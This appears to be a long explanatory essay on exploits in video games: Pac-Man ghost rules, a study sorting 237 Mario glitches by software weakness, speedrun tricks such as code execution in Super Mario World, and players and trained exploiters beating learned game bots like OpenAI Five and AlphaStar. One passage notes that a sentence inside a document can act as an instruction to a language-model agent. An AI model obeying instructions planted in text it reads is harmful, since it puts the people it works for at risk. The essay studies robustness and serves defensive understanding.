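Luring a monster far from home can also hurt other players. Blizzard Watch reported that Hardcore servers would prevent people from leading powerful monsters into beginners' areas, but this did not stop at least one monster. In the forum thread *Hardcore*, a player explained that if someone got a magical effect from a monster called the Lost One Rift Traveler and then teleported to an inn, the monster came along and killed the beginners there. Another player replied that their level 6 character had died that way.

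### Pac-Man's ghosts

The ghosts in Pac-Man (1980) chase the player without planning a route. Pittman (2015), in *The Pac-Man Dossier*, worked out their rules from the game's disassembled code and extensive play. The maze is a grid of tiles, and each ghost has a target tile. Just before a junction, the code measures the straight-line distance to the target from the next tile in each permitted direction, and the ghost takes the direction with the shortest distance. The permitted directions never include reversing. If two directions tie, the order of preference is up, left, down, right.

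The ghosts behave differently because their targets differ:

- Blinky's target is Pac-Man's own tile.
- Pinky's is four tiles ahead of Pac-Man. (When Pac-Man faces up, a programming error also moves it four tiles to the left.)
- To find Inky's, the code draws a line from Blinky to a point two tiles ahead of Pac-Man and doubles its length.
- Clyde's is Pac-Man's tile at a distance of eight tiles or more. Any closer, and Clyde heads for a corner of the maze.

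Players can steer ghosts with these rules. If Pac-Man turns to face Pinky from three tiles away, Pinky's target is one tile behind Pinky. Pinky will then turn off at the next junction if it reaches one before catching Pac-Man. Clyde can circle a stationary Pac-Man, approaching and retreating, until the ghosts' mode changes.

Expert Pac-Man players memorised routes, called patterns, through entire levels. The ghosts switch between chasing and retreating to their corners on a fixed timetable. After Pac-Man eats one of the four large dots, the ghosts turn blue and choose their turns with a random number generator, but the game resets the generator to the same starting value at every new level and after every lost life. The same joystick movements at the same moments therefore produce the same ghost movements. A pattern requires exact timing, and one hesitation can ruin the rest of it.

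The game's design relies on nobody playing a level the same way twice. Starting the random number generator from a different value each time would have spoiled some patterns, but not the most valuable ones. By level 19 the ghosts no longer turn blue, so they no longer make random turns, and every level after the 21st is the same until the game breaks down at level 256. A player could therefore use one good pattern to score points for hours.

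Pac-Man also had a patch that opened a new exploit. Ghosts wait in a central pen until Pac-Man has eaten a certain number of dots. A player could have trapped them there by not eating, so the designers added a timer that releases a ghost after four seconds without a dot, or three seconds on later levels. After a lost life, the game uses a different dot counter, which releases Pinky at 7 dots and Inky at 17, and switches off at 32 only if Clyde is still in the pen. Pittman describes an exploit in which the player loses a life on purpose, stops eating until the timer forces Clyde out, and then eats past 32 dots. Because Clyde is already out, the counter keeps running, but it has no release numbers left. If Pac-Man then eats the ghosts, all except Blinky stay in the pen as long as the player keeps eating dots often enough to hold off the timer.

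## Glitch catalogues: how speedrunners manipulate a game's stored state

The Pac-Man player who keeps the ghosts in their pen exploits a dot counter, not the ghosts' rules for choosing a turn. Players of other games have taken this approach much further by manipulating the game's state, which is everything the program is storing at a given moment, such as the hero's position, whether he is climbing and the number of lives left. Speedrunners do this often, and fans have written long lists of the results.

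### Speedruns and their categories

Speedrunning began in the 1990s with games such as Doom, which set target times for its levels and could save a player's inputs as a small file for others to watch. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main leaderboard site, speedrun.com, now holds more than 5.4 million runs. Players still compete on old games. In October 2026, a player finished Super Mario Bros. (1985) in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, two frames slower than what players believe to be a perfect run.

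Runners compete in categories whose rules each game's players agree on. An any% run only has to reach the end of the game, by any means. A 100% run must also complete the optional objectives, and a glitchless run may not use glitches. Some categories are specific to one game. Super Mario 64 has 120 stars, and its players compete separately to finish with 120, 70, 16, 1 or 0 of them. "No Out Of Bounds" rules forbid leaving the level's intended space. In a seeded run, everyone gets the same random events. Tool-assisted speedruns, in which software replays the inputs frame by frame, are a separate category.

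Glitchless rules require players to decide what a glitch is. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) starts from three kinds of activity that the scholar Newman identified in runs of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. Runners use the intended mechanics unusually well, such as by walking backwards, which is faster than walking forwards. They exploit programming errors to pass through walls. They also manipulate the program's internal records. In a trick called Reverse Bottle Adventure, they exploit items' identification numbers to add items to the hero's inventory or remove them.

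Groß and colleagues count the wall tricks and the inventory tricks as glitches, but admit that players have no consensus on this. Ricksand suggested allowing any mechanic that does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues objected that some technical glitches leave no trace in that world, and that a story's audience partly decides what is true in it. In practice, players often settle the question by vote.

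### 237 glitches in four Mario games

Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024), in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, asked whether the faults behind such glitches are ones software engineers already know. They took 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, and matched each to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of programming weaknesses. They then sorted the entries into the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a coarser scheme of eight groups, despite its name.

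Their worked example is the wall jump in Super Mario Bros. On every frame, the code moves Mario according to his speed without checking for obstacles, then pushes him back if he has ended up inside one. When he hits a brick wall, he is briefly slightly inside it. Each brick counts as a surface, so if his foot is on one when the player presses jump, the code treats him as standing on the ground and lets him jump again. This happens because the code checks whether he can jump before it corrects his position, and the team classified the glitch as "Incorrect Behavior Order".

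| Group of weaknesses | Super Mario Bros. (1985) | Super Mario Bros. 3 (1988) | Super Mario World (1990) | Super Mario 64 (1996) | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Errors | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input validation and representation | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
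| Code quality | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
| Environment | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0%) |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Time-and-state faults include steps in the wrong order and values that the code fails to set or clear. The "errors" group covers poor handling of situations the programmers did not plan for. The input validation and representation group includes numbers too large for their storage and code that reads past the end of a list. The two remaining groups, for security features and for boundaries between software components, had no glitches.

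Between the first game and the last, input-validation faults fell from half of the glitches to a twentieth, while time-and-state faults rose from 28% to 54%. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers made fewer basic mistakes as they gained experience and better tools, but that the games had more and more state to keep consistent. Super Mario Bros. has a little over 8,000 lines of code, while a reconstruction of Super Mario 64's code has more than 600,000.

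The rise in time-and-state faults may be partly due to how the team divided the work. One author did the first coding of the three older games and another did Super Mario 64. A third merged their results, and all of them discussed the codes until they agreed, but some difference between the two coders could remain. Within the three games that one person coded, input-validation faults still fell, from 50% to 28% to 14%. Time-and-state faults went from 28% to 41% and then 39%, a much weaker trend. Super Mario 64 also supplied nearly half the sample. Without it, time-and-state faults make up 37% of the total instead of 45%.

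The team reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games. They relied on videos for the glitches in Super Mario 64 because they weren't skilled enough to perform them. The causes are less certain than the glitches, because the team inferred them from what happened on screen and chose not to consult the reconstructed source code that fans have published. They acknowledge that their broadest label, for badly handled exceptional conditions, probably covers some more specific faults.

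The wiki also contains only the faults that players noticed and thought worth writing down, so it is unlikely to include stored values that go wrong without any visible effect. Many entries are of no obvious use to a speedrunner. In Super Mario 64, for example, the level's music restarts if Mario jumps off a Koopa shell the instant he gets on it. The 45% is therefore a share of recorded glitches, and the share among tricks that save time in races could be quite different.

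### Seven weaknesses without a code

For 58 of the 237 glitches, Forward and colleagues found no suitable CWE entry. They created seven new ones.

| New weakness | Glitches | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | Mario jumps from a boundary wall onto a castle roof that should be out of reach |
| Correct but surprising behaviour | 14 | Mario enters a pipe too early in a level that scrolls by itself, and loses a life after he has gone in |
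| Entity limit | 9 | All the slots for moving objects are full, so an enemy plant is invisible |
| State exit too early | 5 | The music restarts after Mario jumps straight off a shell |
| Incorrectly shared behaviour | 5 | A flying bullet behaves like a lift |
| Improper correction of an illegal state | 3 | The code pushes Mario out of a wall on the wrong side |
| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 | A growing vine stops growing if it goes off screen |

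Forward and colleagues think most of these faults could occur in ordinary software, and they compare surprising but correct behaviour to a program that confuses its users. Entity limits resemble the memory shortages that all programs face. An ordinary program that runs short tends to slow down or refuse new work, but a game may leave out part of a level, and a speedrunner can walk through the gap. Bad boundaries are the most likely to be specific to games, because most software doesn't have anyone moving around a space. Sixteen of the 20 bad boundaries come from Super Mario 64, the only three-dimensional game of the four.

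### A check made too early

Programs often check a condition and rely on the result later. If the condition changes in between, the program acts on a result that is no longer true. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Forward and colleagues classified 17 glitches as faults of this kind, all in Super Mario 64.

One of them lets Mario win a race in zero seconds. A turtle called Koopa the Quick races Mario to a flagpole, and the glitch works like this:

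1. Mario comes near Koopa the Quick while he is in the air, and the code decides that a race should start.
2. The code puts off the start until Mario lands.
3. The player steers Mario into a cannon, which fires him towards another cannon, and so on across the level. He doesn't land in between, so the clock doesn't start.
4. Mario lands at the flagpole. The race starts, and it ends at once because he is already at the finish.

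Starting a race made sense when Mario was next to his opponent, but the code should have checked his position again when he landed.

In the other well-known case, the gap between check and use is much shorter. MIPS is a rabbit that Mario can catch and carry. The player has Mario pick up MIPS and stand with his back against a wall or door. While Mario holds MIPS, the code confirms that he is inside the permitted area. When he puts MIPS down, the code moves Mario back a few pixels, because the model of Mario carrying a rabbit is larger than the ordinary one. It doesn't check the new position, so Mario can end up on the far side of a locked door.

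The Escapist reports that players can finish the game with 16 stars, instead of the normal minimum of 70, by using this trick and another that sends Mario backwards up a long staircase at enormous speed.

### State left over from before

The most common single weakness in the study was incomplete cleanup, with 32 glitches across all four games. In these glitches, an event ends and the code resets most of its values but misses one.

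If a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2 of Super Mario Bros., the level restarts with him back at the beginning, but he still appears to be climbing even though there is no vine there. Presumably the code reset his position without clearing the value that marks him as a climber. Falling off a vine or reaching the top would normally clear that value, but the programmers seem to have overlooked the case where he dies halfway up.

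Super Mario Bros. 3 has a similar fault on the map between levels. If Mario is in a boat when he uses a magic whistle to travel to another island, he can walk on the sea there. Forward and colleagues suspect that a stored value allowing movement over water stays on after the boat is gone.

Later games with far bigger budgets have the same problem. A developer writing on Game Developer showed a mission in which explosions repeated endlessly, and said one possible cause was that the code had not reset its counters when the mission restarted. The developer advises that when a character leaves a vehicle, the code should check every condition for walking before the character takes a step. This helps with exits the programmer remembers to list, but the vine problem came from an exit that nobody had listed.

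### A correction in the wrong direction

Games constantly have to correct situations that should be impossible. As the wall jump shows, the code in Super Mario Bros. lets Mario enter a wall and then moves him opposite to the way he is facing until he is out, which works as long as he faces the wall.

Suppose a wall occupies positions 100 to 116, counted from left to right (the numbers are invented), and Mario approaches from the left. His speed carries him to 102, inside the wall, and the code moves him out backwards, relative to the direction he is facing. If he is facing right, he moves left to 99, the side he came from. But if the player turns him to face left just before he enters the wall, his momentum still carries him to 102, and the code then moves him right to 117, so he passes through the wall.

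Players call this the wall moonwalk and use it to skip whole sections of a level. The repair routine works as written, but it assumes that a character inside a wall must have walked in forwards, and the player has found a way to make that false. Only three of the 237 glitches are of this type, but one is enough to make the walls in a level unreliable.

Forward and colleagues give a more general reason why games accumulate such faults. Most software can refuse a strange request or stop with an error message. A game that did this would destroy the player's progress, so its code tries to repair the state and keep running, and sometimes the repaired state is stranger than the original.

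### Numbers that don't fit

In Super Mario Bros., the game ends if a player with 128 lives loses one. The study lists this as an integer error, in which a whole number goes outside the range its storage allows. The most elaborate glitch of this kind is in Super Mario 64, where players exploit the two different ways the program represents Mario's position.

The program stores the position as a 32-bit number that can become very large, but it converts the position to a 16-bit whole number when it checks for walls and floors. A 16-bit whole number can only represent the 65,536 values from −32,768 to 32,767. If the position is outside that range, the conversion drops its higher digits and it wraps round to a value inside the range.

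| Mario's stored position | Position used to check for walls and floors |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 32,767 | 32,767 |
| 33,000 | 33,000 − 65,536 = −32,536 |
| 66,536 | 66,536 − 65,536 = 1,000 |
| 132,072 | 132,072 − 2 × 65,536 = 1,000 |

At coordinate 66,536, Mario is far outside the level, but the code checks for a floor at 1,000, where there may well be one. In collision checks, the level repeats every 65,536 units in each direction, and players call the copies parallel universes.

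Getting to one requires enormous speed. Forward and colleagues mention that a player would need to use other glitches to build up Mario's momentum for 12 hours. That makes the trick useless for players trying to finish quickly, but others compete to finish levels with as few button presses as possible, and they may accept the 12-hour wait to avoid a single press.

### Choosing the random numbers

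Games usually compute each random number from the one before. The sequence only looks random, so players can get a number they want if their actions affect when the game takes the next one. Pac-Man players could rely on the game to reset its generator, but Super Mario 64 players have to get the right number through their own actions.

Yoshi, a friendly dinosaur, wanders at random on the castle roof. In principle, he could step by chance onto a sloping part of the roof, a position the programmers evidently didn't plan for. This would be rare, but a player can make it happen on demand by extensively manipulating the game's random numbers. If Mario then talks to him, Yoshi may run off the roof or vanish, or the game may get stuck in a scene that never ends.

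### Straight to the credits

Super Mario World players can choose which part of the game's program runs next. Forward and colleagues describe a run in which the player SethBling reached the closing credits in 45 seconds without completing any levels.

The console stores the position of every moving object as numbers in memory. On the first level, SethBling jumps and throws shells until several objects are at exactly the right pixels for those numbers to also form a pointer, the address of another place in memory. He then exploits a flaw in how the game loads objects to make the console jump to the code at that address, which plays the credits. The console cannot distinguish an address formed by the positions of shells from one set by a programmer.

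The same approach can make a game run code that was never part of it. Cook and colleagues mention a tool-assisted run of Super Mario World that writes new instructions into the console's memory, then runs them. At one speedrunning event, a team used bugs of this kind to turn the game into a version of Super Mario Maker, which Nintendo released in 2015, 25 years after Super Mario World. Attackers exploit ordinary software in much the same way, though Forward and colleagues observe that speedrunners and security researchers have had little contact.

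### Earlier classifications, and "artificial stupidity"

Two older studies covered many more games in less detail. In 2007 Bainbridge and Bainbridge collected 751 glitches from 155 games and sorted 580 of them into ten categories by cause. According to Forward and colleagues, these categories are broad, such as "bad code". They may be enough to compare kinds of game, but they wouldn't distinguish the invisible vine from the wall moonwalk.

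*What went wrong* (Lewis, Whitehead and Wardrip-Fruin, 2010) classifies bugs by how they look to a player, without speculating about causes. Its main division is between temporal and non-temporal bugs. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with Mario's jump. Jumping higher than he should is a non-temporal bug, because a single picture is enough to reveal it. The bug is temporal if he reaches the right height and then hovers there, since each picture looks normal and an observer has to compare several moments to notice the fault.

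This division is different from the time-and-state group in the Mario study, despite the similar name. The vine glitch happens because the code failed to clear a value when Mario died earlier. But a single image of Mario climbing thin air is enough to show that something is wrong, so the glitch is probably non-temporal when classified by appearance.

Lewis and colleagues also have a category called artificial stupidity, for characters whose behaviour destroys the illusion that they are intelligent. Butt and colleagues adopted it unchanged. Their example is the dinosaurs in Trespasser, whose simulated emotions were supposed to guide them towards suitable behaviour. Instead they switched rapidly between activities, and sometimes stood still and twitched. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) puts a ghost from the horror game Phasmophobia in the same category.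 The ghost got stuck on a piece of furniture and looked around while the players it was meant to frighten laughed.

Forward and colleagues treat artificial stupidity as roughly equivalent to two of their own labels, correct but surprising behaviour and badly handled exceptional conditions. Butt and colleagues restrict artificial stupidity to game AI and whatever it controls, but the two labels cover anything the program does oddly in an unusual situation. They include the pipe that makes Mario lose a life, where no character makes a decision. The 43 glitches with those labels therefore can't all be counted as failures of characters.

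Bug fixes announced by developers are a useful check on catalogues compiled by players. In *We’ll Fix It in Post*, Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) labelled 12,122 of these fixes from updates to 30 popular games. They began with the 11 bug types of Lewis and colleagues and had to add nine. They explain that a scheme based on videos and complaints misses subtle bugs, such as those in background variables that the player never sees. Character AI is one of the 20 types. The most frequent fixes were for wrong information, faulty graphics, and actions that were wrongly possible or impossible.

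Exploits were among the three rarest bug types in the update notes, although players' own lists are full of them. This is partly because Truelove and colleagues gave each bug a single label for its main effect, so some exploitable bugs may be under other headings. Developers may also leave an exploit alone if it harms nobody, as Bethesda did with Skyrim's buckets. Still, the 47 developers who answered the team's survey thought exploits could seriously damage a game. Only crashes and action bugs received more votes for a severe effect.

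### Which of these faults could affect an agent

Most of the glitches in the Mario study are faults in the game program, not in a character's judgement. The wall moonwalk doesn't need an opponent, and Koopa the Quick would lose the zero-second race however well he ran. Yoshi's walk onto the slope involves a character's movement, but he takes that step at random. A catalogue like this is therefore weak evidence about how well game characters make decisions. But several of the mechanisms could affect any agent, scripted or learned, that stores information and uses it later.

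A check can go out of date whenever an agent observes before it acts. A character in F.E.A.R. updates its sensors only at intervals, so it could run to a hiding place that is no longer safe. A learned agent that operates a computer could read a page, choose a button, and click after the page has changed. In both cases, an opponent who knows the length of the delay can try to change something during it, much as the player does between Koopa's starting signal and Mario's landing.

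Incomplete cleanup is possible only when memory outlasts the task it was for. The code around a recurrent network normally has to clear the network's hidden state before each new match. Otherwise, the network starts with hidden state left over from the last match. Training might offer little protection, because it may never have combined an opening position with the memory of a finished game. As with the vine, the fix would be to clear the value on every exit.

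Truncation can cause perceptual aliasing, where different states look the same. The code that checks for floors treats a Mario at coordinate 66,536 as identical to one at 1,000. An agent whose input was shortened in the same way couldn't tell the two positions apart either, and more training on the shortened numbers wouldn't help.

A faulty correction can happen only where a second piece of code overrides the agent. EA's trained goalkeeper is a network inside an otherwise scripted character, and many machines have a fixed safety rule that takes over from the main controller. Such a rule can fail the way the wall code does if its designers assumed that the agent would get into trouble in the usual way.

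The jump to the credits is harder to apply to AI agents. It works because the console keeps positions and addresses in the same memory and will treat one as the other. A network that plays Go has no equivalent, since it never runs its input as code. Agents built on language models have something closer to it. They receive both their instructions and the documents they work on as text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction.

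## Public matches: people trying to beat learned game bots

Between 2017 and 2019, two AI companies let people play against learned agents in popular competitive games. OpenAI trained bots, programs that take a human player's place, for Dota 2, and DeepMind trained an agent called AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II. No public contest of the same size seems to have followed, so these matches are still the best record of thousands of people testing a learned agent with the kind of tricks that had long worked on guards and dungeon monsters.

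In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's ancient, a structure in the team's base. Each player controls one hero. Both bases steadily send out creeps, small scripted soldiers that walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Towers guard the paths to each base. In the one-on-one version, each side has a single hero.

### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played one-on-one and learned by self-play. *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its results over five days that August. The bot beat the professional Arteezy 10–0, the former world champion Dendi 2–0, and Sumail, a top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

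A professional player called Pajkatt won a game against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. He bought a magic wand, an item that can restore health, much earlier than players usually do, then baited the bot into a fight and healed himself. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone with an early wand. OpenAI had given its bots a few dozen sets of items to use, and this one wasn't included. The team added it and continued training.

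Self-play also produced tactics that only made sense against copies of the bot. Two days after Pajkatt's win, the newest bot began to lose a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. It was baiting its copies into attacking too aggressively, though the behavior looked like a fault. More self-play taught the copies to counter the bait. In the meantime, the team used Monday's bot for the first wave and the newest bot for the rest of the match, and finished connecting the two twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

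OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the game's annual championship, where visitors played more than 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means possible. Some ideas failed, such as distracting the bot with couriers, the units that carry items. Three kinds of attack worked:

- In creep pulling, the player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps away.
- In the speed opening, the player bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start. They could get a quick kill, then had to use that head start to kill the bot once more.
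- In the level-1 kill, the player hit the bot with three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in a short time.

The speed opening depends on the same difference in speed as kiting. The level-1 kill is closer to ordinary good play than to an exploit. It took a lot of skill, and the players who managed it were rated 6,000 to 7,000, while 58% of all players were rated below 3,000. OpenAI did not report how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won, so the event shows that these attacks worked but not how reliably.

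### Creep pulling and luring

Creep pulling is the most similar of the three to luring a scripted character. The player waited near the bot's towers for its creeps to appear, then got the creeps to chase them. After repeating this, the player had dozens of creeps following them around the map. Presumably the player's own creeps then met little resistance, and the bot's tower eventually fell.

The creeps, like lured dungeon monsters, were following a rule that made them chase. The bot stayed where it was and lost because it had no useful response to its creeps being lured away. A person would soon have noticed the creeps running the wrong way, even without having seen the trick before. The bot most likely failed because its copies never tried creep pulling, which brings an advantage only after a long series of actions that gain nothing at first.

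The repairs differ too. Blizzard's programmers could fix a leash exploit by changing the leash rule, but OpenAI's bot had no written rule about missing creeps to change. OpenAI expected to fix all three weaknesses the way it had fixed the wand problem, by adding the situations to training. That method handles one known trick at a time. OpenAI acknowledged that the full five-on-five game would need a system that could cope with strange situations it had never seen.

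Two years later, OpenAI's five-a-side bot seemed to have a related gap. In the forum thread *OpenAI bot crushes Dota 2 champions*, Galdorf quoted a report that the bot had apparently never learned "pulling" in millions of games against itself, so it had no effective response when people did it.

### OpenAI Five Arena

The five-a-side bot, OpenAI Five, consisted of five copies of one neural network with about 159 million parameters. Each copy controlled one hero and had its own memory. In 2018 it lost to the professional team paiN Gaming, which used what OpenAI called high-level strategic pushes. After training with eight times as much computation, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019.

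OpenAI (2019) then announced Arena, in which anyone could play Five from a Thursday evening until the end of Sunday, about 78 hours. OpenAI wanted to find out how exploitable Five was. It said it had known that clever strategies could beat the one-on-one bot, but didn't know whether they could beat Five. Irpan predicted in a blog post that somebody would find a simple trick the bot couldn't handle, because so many people would be trying that their number would matter more than their skill.

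*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Five played 3,193 teams and lost to 29 of them. Many teams quit when they were losing, and some left as soon as they saw an unfavourable choice of heroes. The headline figure counts those games as wins for Five.

| | Games | Five won | Five lost | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All games | 7,257 | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% |
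| Without abandoned games | 4,117 | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% |

The abandoned games therefore make little difference to the rate, though they make up more than two-fifths of the wins.

The bot's 42 losses were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) attributes ten of them to one team. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* puts the win rate of teams with at least one win at 24%. If that figure is right, those 29 teams played about 175 games in total, or six each, while the average team played just over two. Persistence seems to have helped, though a team that plays more games also has more chances of a lucky win.

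Repeated attempts could help teams because OpenAI had switched off Five's learning for the event. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that everyone faced the same version, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. Players also compared notes on Reddit and Discord.

### How the ten-win team played

According to ONE Esports, the team won its ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking along a lane where the opponents aren't, and by avoiding the large group fights that Five was good at. The players also killed Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so Five's heroes could do little even when they reached the base.

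The team used invisibility to escape ambushes and to get away after attacking buildings. Five had not properly learned to deal with this. It was also slow to defend its ancient, so the players bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed.

The bucket blocked the shopkeeper's view, but these bots' failures weren't caused by poor vision. Instead of reading a screen, Five received about 16,000 values from the game at each step, including the positions and health of the units a human player could see. It even had an advantage over people, who have to click on different parts of the map to see what Five received all at once. The earlier one-on-one bot also read game data through an interface. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that Five lacked a few small pieces of information available to people, but an attack on the ancient was surely not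 one of them.

Human players can't see an invisible hero either, but they remember that it was there a moment ago and guess where it went. Five had a memory, so in principle it could have learned to do the same.

Some of Five's weaknesses, however, were in hand-written code, which decided the order in which the heroes bought items, which items they held in reserve and how they used the courier. According to ONE Esports, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called these scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but said Five could still learn to deal with invisibility. The two problems may be connected, because players usually need special items to reveal invisible heroes, and a trained network can't make full use of those items if a script controls the shopping.

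### Testing Brockman's claim

After Arena, Brockman said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". He was largely right that exploiting Five wasn't easy. Skyrim players found the bucket trick on the day the game came out, and it required no skill. GamesBeat reported that it took 459 games for anyone to win in Arena. The first winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, although some people accused them of cheating. The 115 people who beat Five had an average rating of 6,500, so most were experts. Irpan's prediction was therefore only half right. Somebody did find a strategy that Five couldn't handle, but skill still mattered a great deal.

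An exploit can be hard to carry out and still work nearly every time. If the ten-win team had only had the average team's chance of winning each game, about 0.6%, ten straight wins would have been practically impossible. Even a team that wins three games out of four has only about a 6% chance of winning a given ten in a row. The players had almost certainly found a method that beat Five in most games, at least when they carried it out.

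Brockman also said that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert. Arena is much weaker evidence for that. It lasted less than four days, which gave the winning method little time to spread. OpenAI then retired Five as a competitor, so nobody could simplify the method or teach it to weaker players, as players of other games have done with many difficult tricks.

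### Why 99.4% says little about the worst case

Most Arena teams played a couple of games, and many were probably there for fun. Five's 99.4% win rate is its average against all the teams. Suppose a bot loses every time to one trick, but only one team knows it and uses it in ten games. If the bot wins all its other games, its win rate over 7,257 games is still 99.9%.

Berner and colleagues provided a direct illustration when they later trained a second agent from scratch, using the final version of the code and about a fifth of the computation. It beat Five in over 98% of games. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and assume that two perfect players would average ½ each. Five averaged less than 0.02 against this opponent, so its exploitability was at least 0.48, when the maximum is 0.5. The second agent was simply a better player, and OpenAI hadn't trained it to look for Five's faults. (Researchers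 later did train opponents to look for the faults of strong Go programs, and found serious ones.)

Public matches show what weaknesses motivated players can find in the time they get. Any weakness they find is real, and repeated wins are good evidence that players can exploit it reliably. If they find none, that is reassuring only about opponents with similar skill and patience. After the team OG lost 2–0 to the bot, OG's captain, N0tail, said in an interview quoted by Irpan that OG would surely win one game out of five, and would win very reliably if the team could play 50. He thought the bot had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with what each team could see of the map.

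### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates AlphaStar's first matches against professionals to December 2018, when it beat TLO 5–0 and then MaNa 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa won a live game against a new version that had a more limited view of the map.

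According to The Escapist, MaNa had noticed that AlphaStar tended to move its army as one group, and he used this to beat it. When a huge army was heading for his base, he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. They were no serious threat, and AlphaStar could have ignored them and won, but it brought its whole army home.

This resembles luring a scripted character even more than creep pulling does, because the agent itself gave up a strong position to chase a distraction. But a single game against an early prototype can't show how often the trick would have worked, or how much the new restrictions on AlphaStar's view contributed.

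### Agents trained to find AlphaStar's weaknesses

DeepMind built a search for exploits into the training of its next version. The *AlphaStar* paper (2019) compares this to practising with a friend who tries to expose your flaws rather than to become the best player. In ordinary self-play, an agent may learn to beat its latest copy and forget how to beat an older one. It can then cycle through the same strategies, like a player who keeps switching from rock to paper to scissors.

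In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of twelve agents that trained together for 44 days. Three were main agents, which had to beat everyone. Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents. When a main exploiter could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a frozen copy as a future opponent and reset the exploiter to look for new strategies. The other six, called league exploiters, looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

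An exploiter is useful only if the main agents play it often enough to learn from it. In about half of its games, a main agent played frozen opponents, each chosen with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p. Here x is the share of games the main agent won against that opponent, and a higher p favours difficult opponents more strongly. The following invented example uses three opponents and p = 2.

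| Frozen opponent | Main agent wins | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of these games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old copy | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Recent copy | 90% | 0.01 | 4% |
| Exploiter | 50% | 0.25 | 96% |

If each opponent played an equal share of the games, the main agent could lose half its games against the exploiter and still win 80% overall. With hundreds of opponents, one exploiter would hardly affect the average.

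Vinyals and colleagues tested the idea on a smaller scale, with one map and one match-up. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The comparison somewhat favours training with exploiters, because 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters, a type of opponent the first group had never faced in training.

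Exploiters can only find what their own training leads them to try. Vinyals and colleagues thought it very unlikely that an agent used to ground units would discover by chance how to fight with aircraft, since its first clumsy attempts would lose games. They therefore started every agent from a network that imitated human games, and penalised agents that strayed too far from it. OpenAI's bots did not start from human games, which may be one reason they never discovered pulling.

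The finished AlphaStar agents played anonymously on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The anonymity largely prevented these matches from testing whether training with the exploiters had worked, because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't practise against it. Each of the three main agents also played only 30 games in the final test. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". MaNa, quoted in DeepMind's announcement, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

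### A challenge for 2026

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match in 2026 between Grok 5, an AI model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. The match doesn't seem to have taken place by early December 2026.

Under the rules reported in VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, could not access the game's data, and could react no faster than a person. Unlike the Dota bots, it could lose by misreading the screen. But a match against one team, T1, would be more like OpenAI Five's two games against OG than like Arena, so T1 would have little time to find a weakness and exploit it again.

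## Controlled experiments: opponents trained to beat one learned agent

Players had only a few days to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. Researchers can search for much longer by freezing a finished agent, called the victim, and training a second agent to make it fail using only legal actions. This second agent is called an adversarial policy. Researchers can then play hundreds of games to measure how often the victim loses, and alter the victim to find out why.

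### A blocker that never stands up

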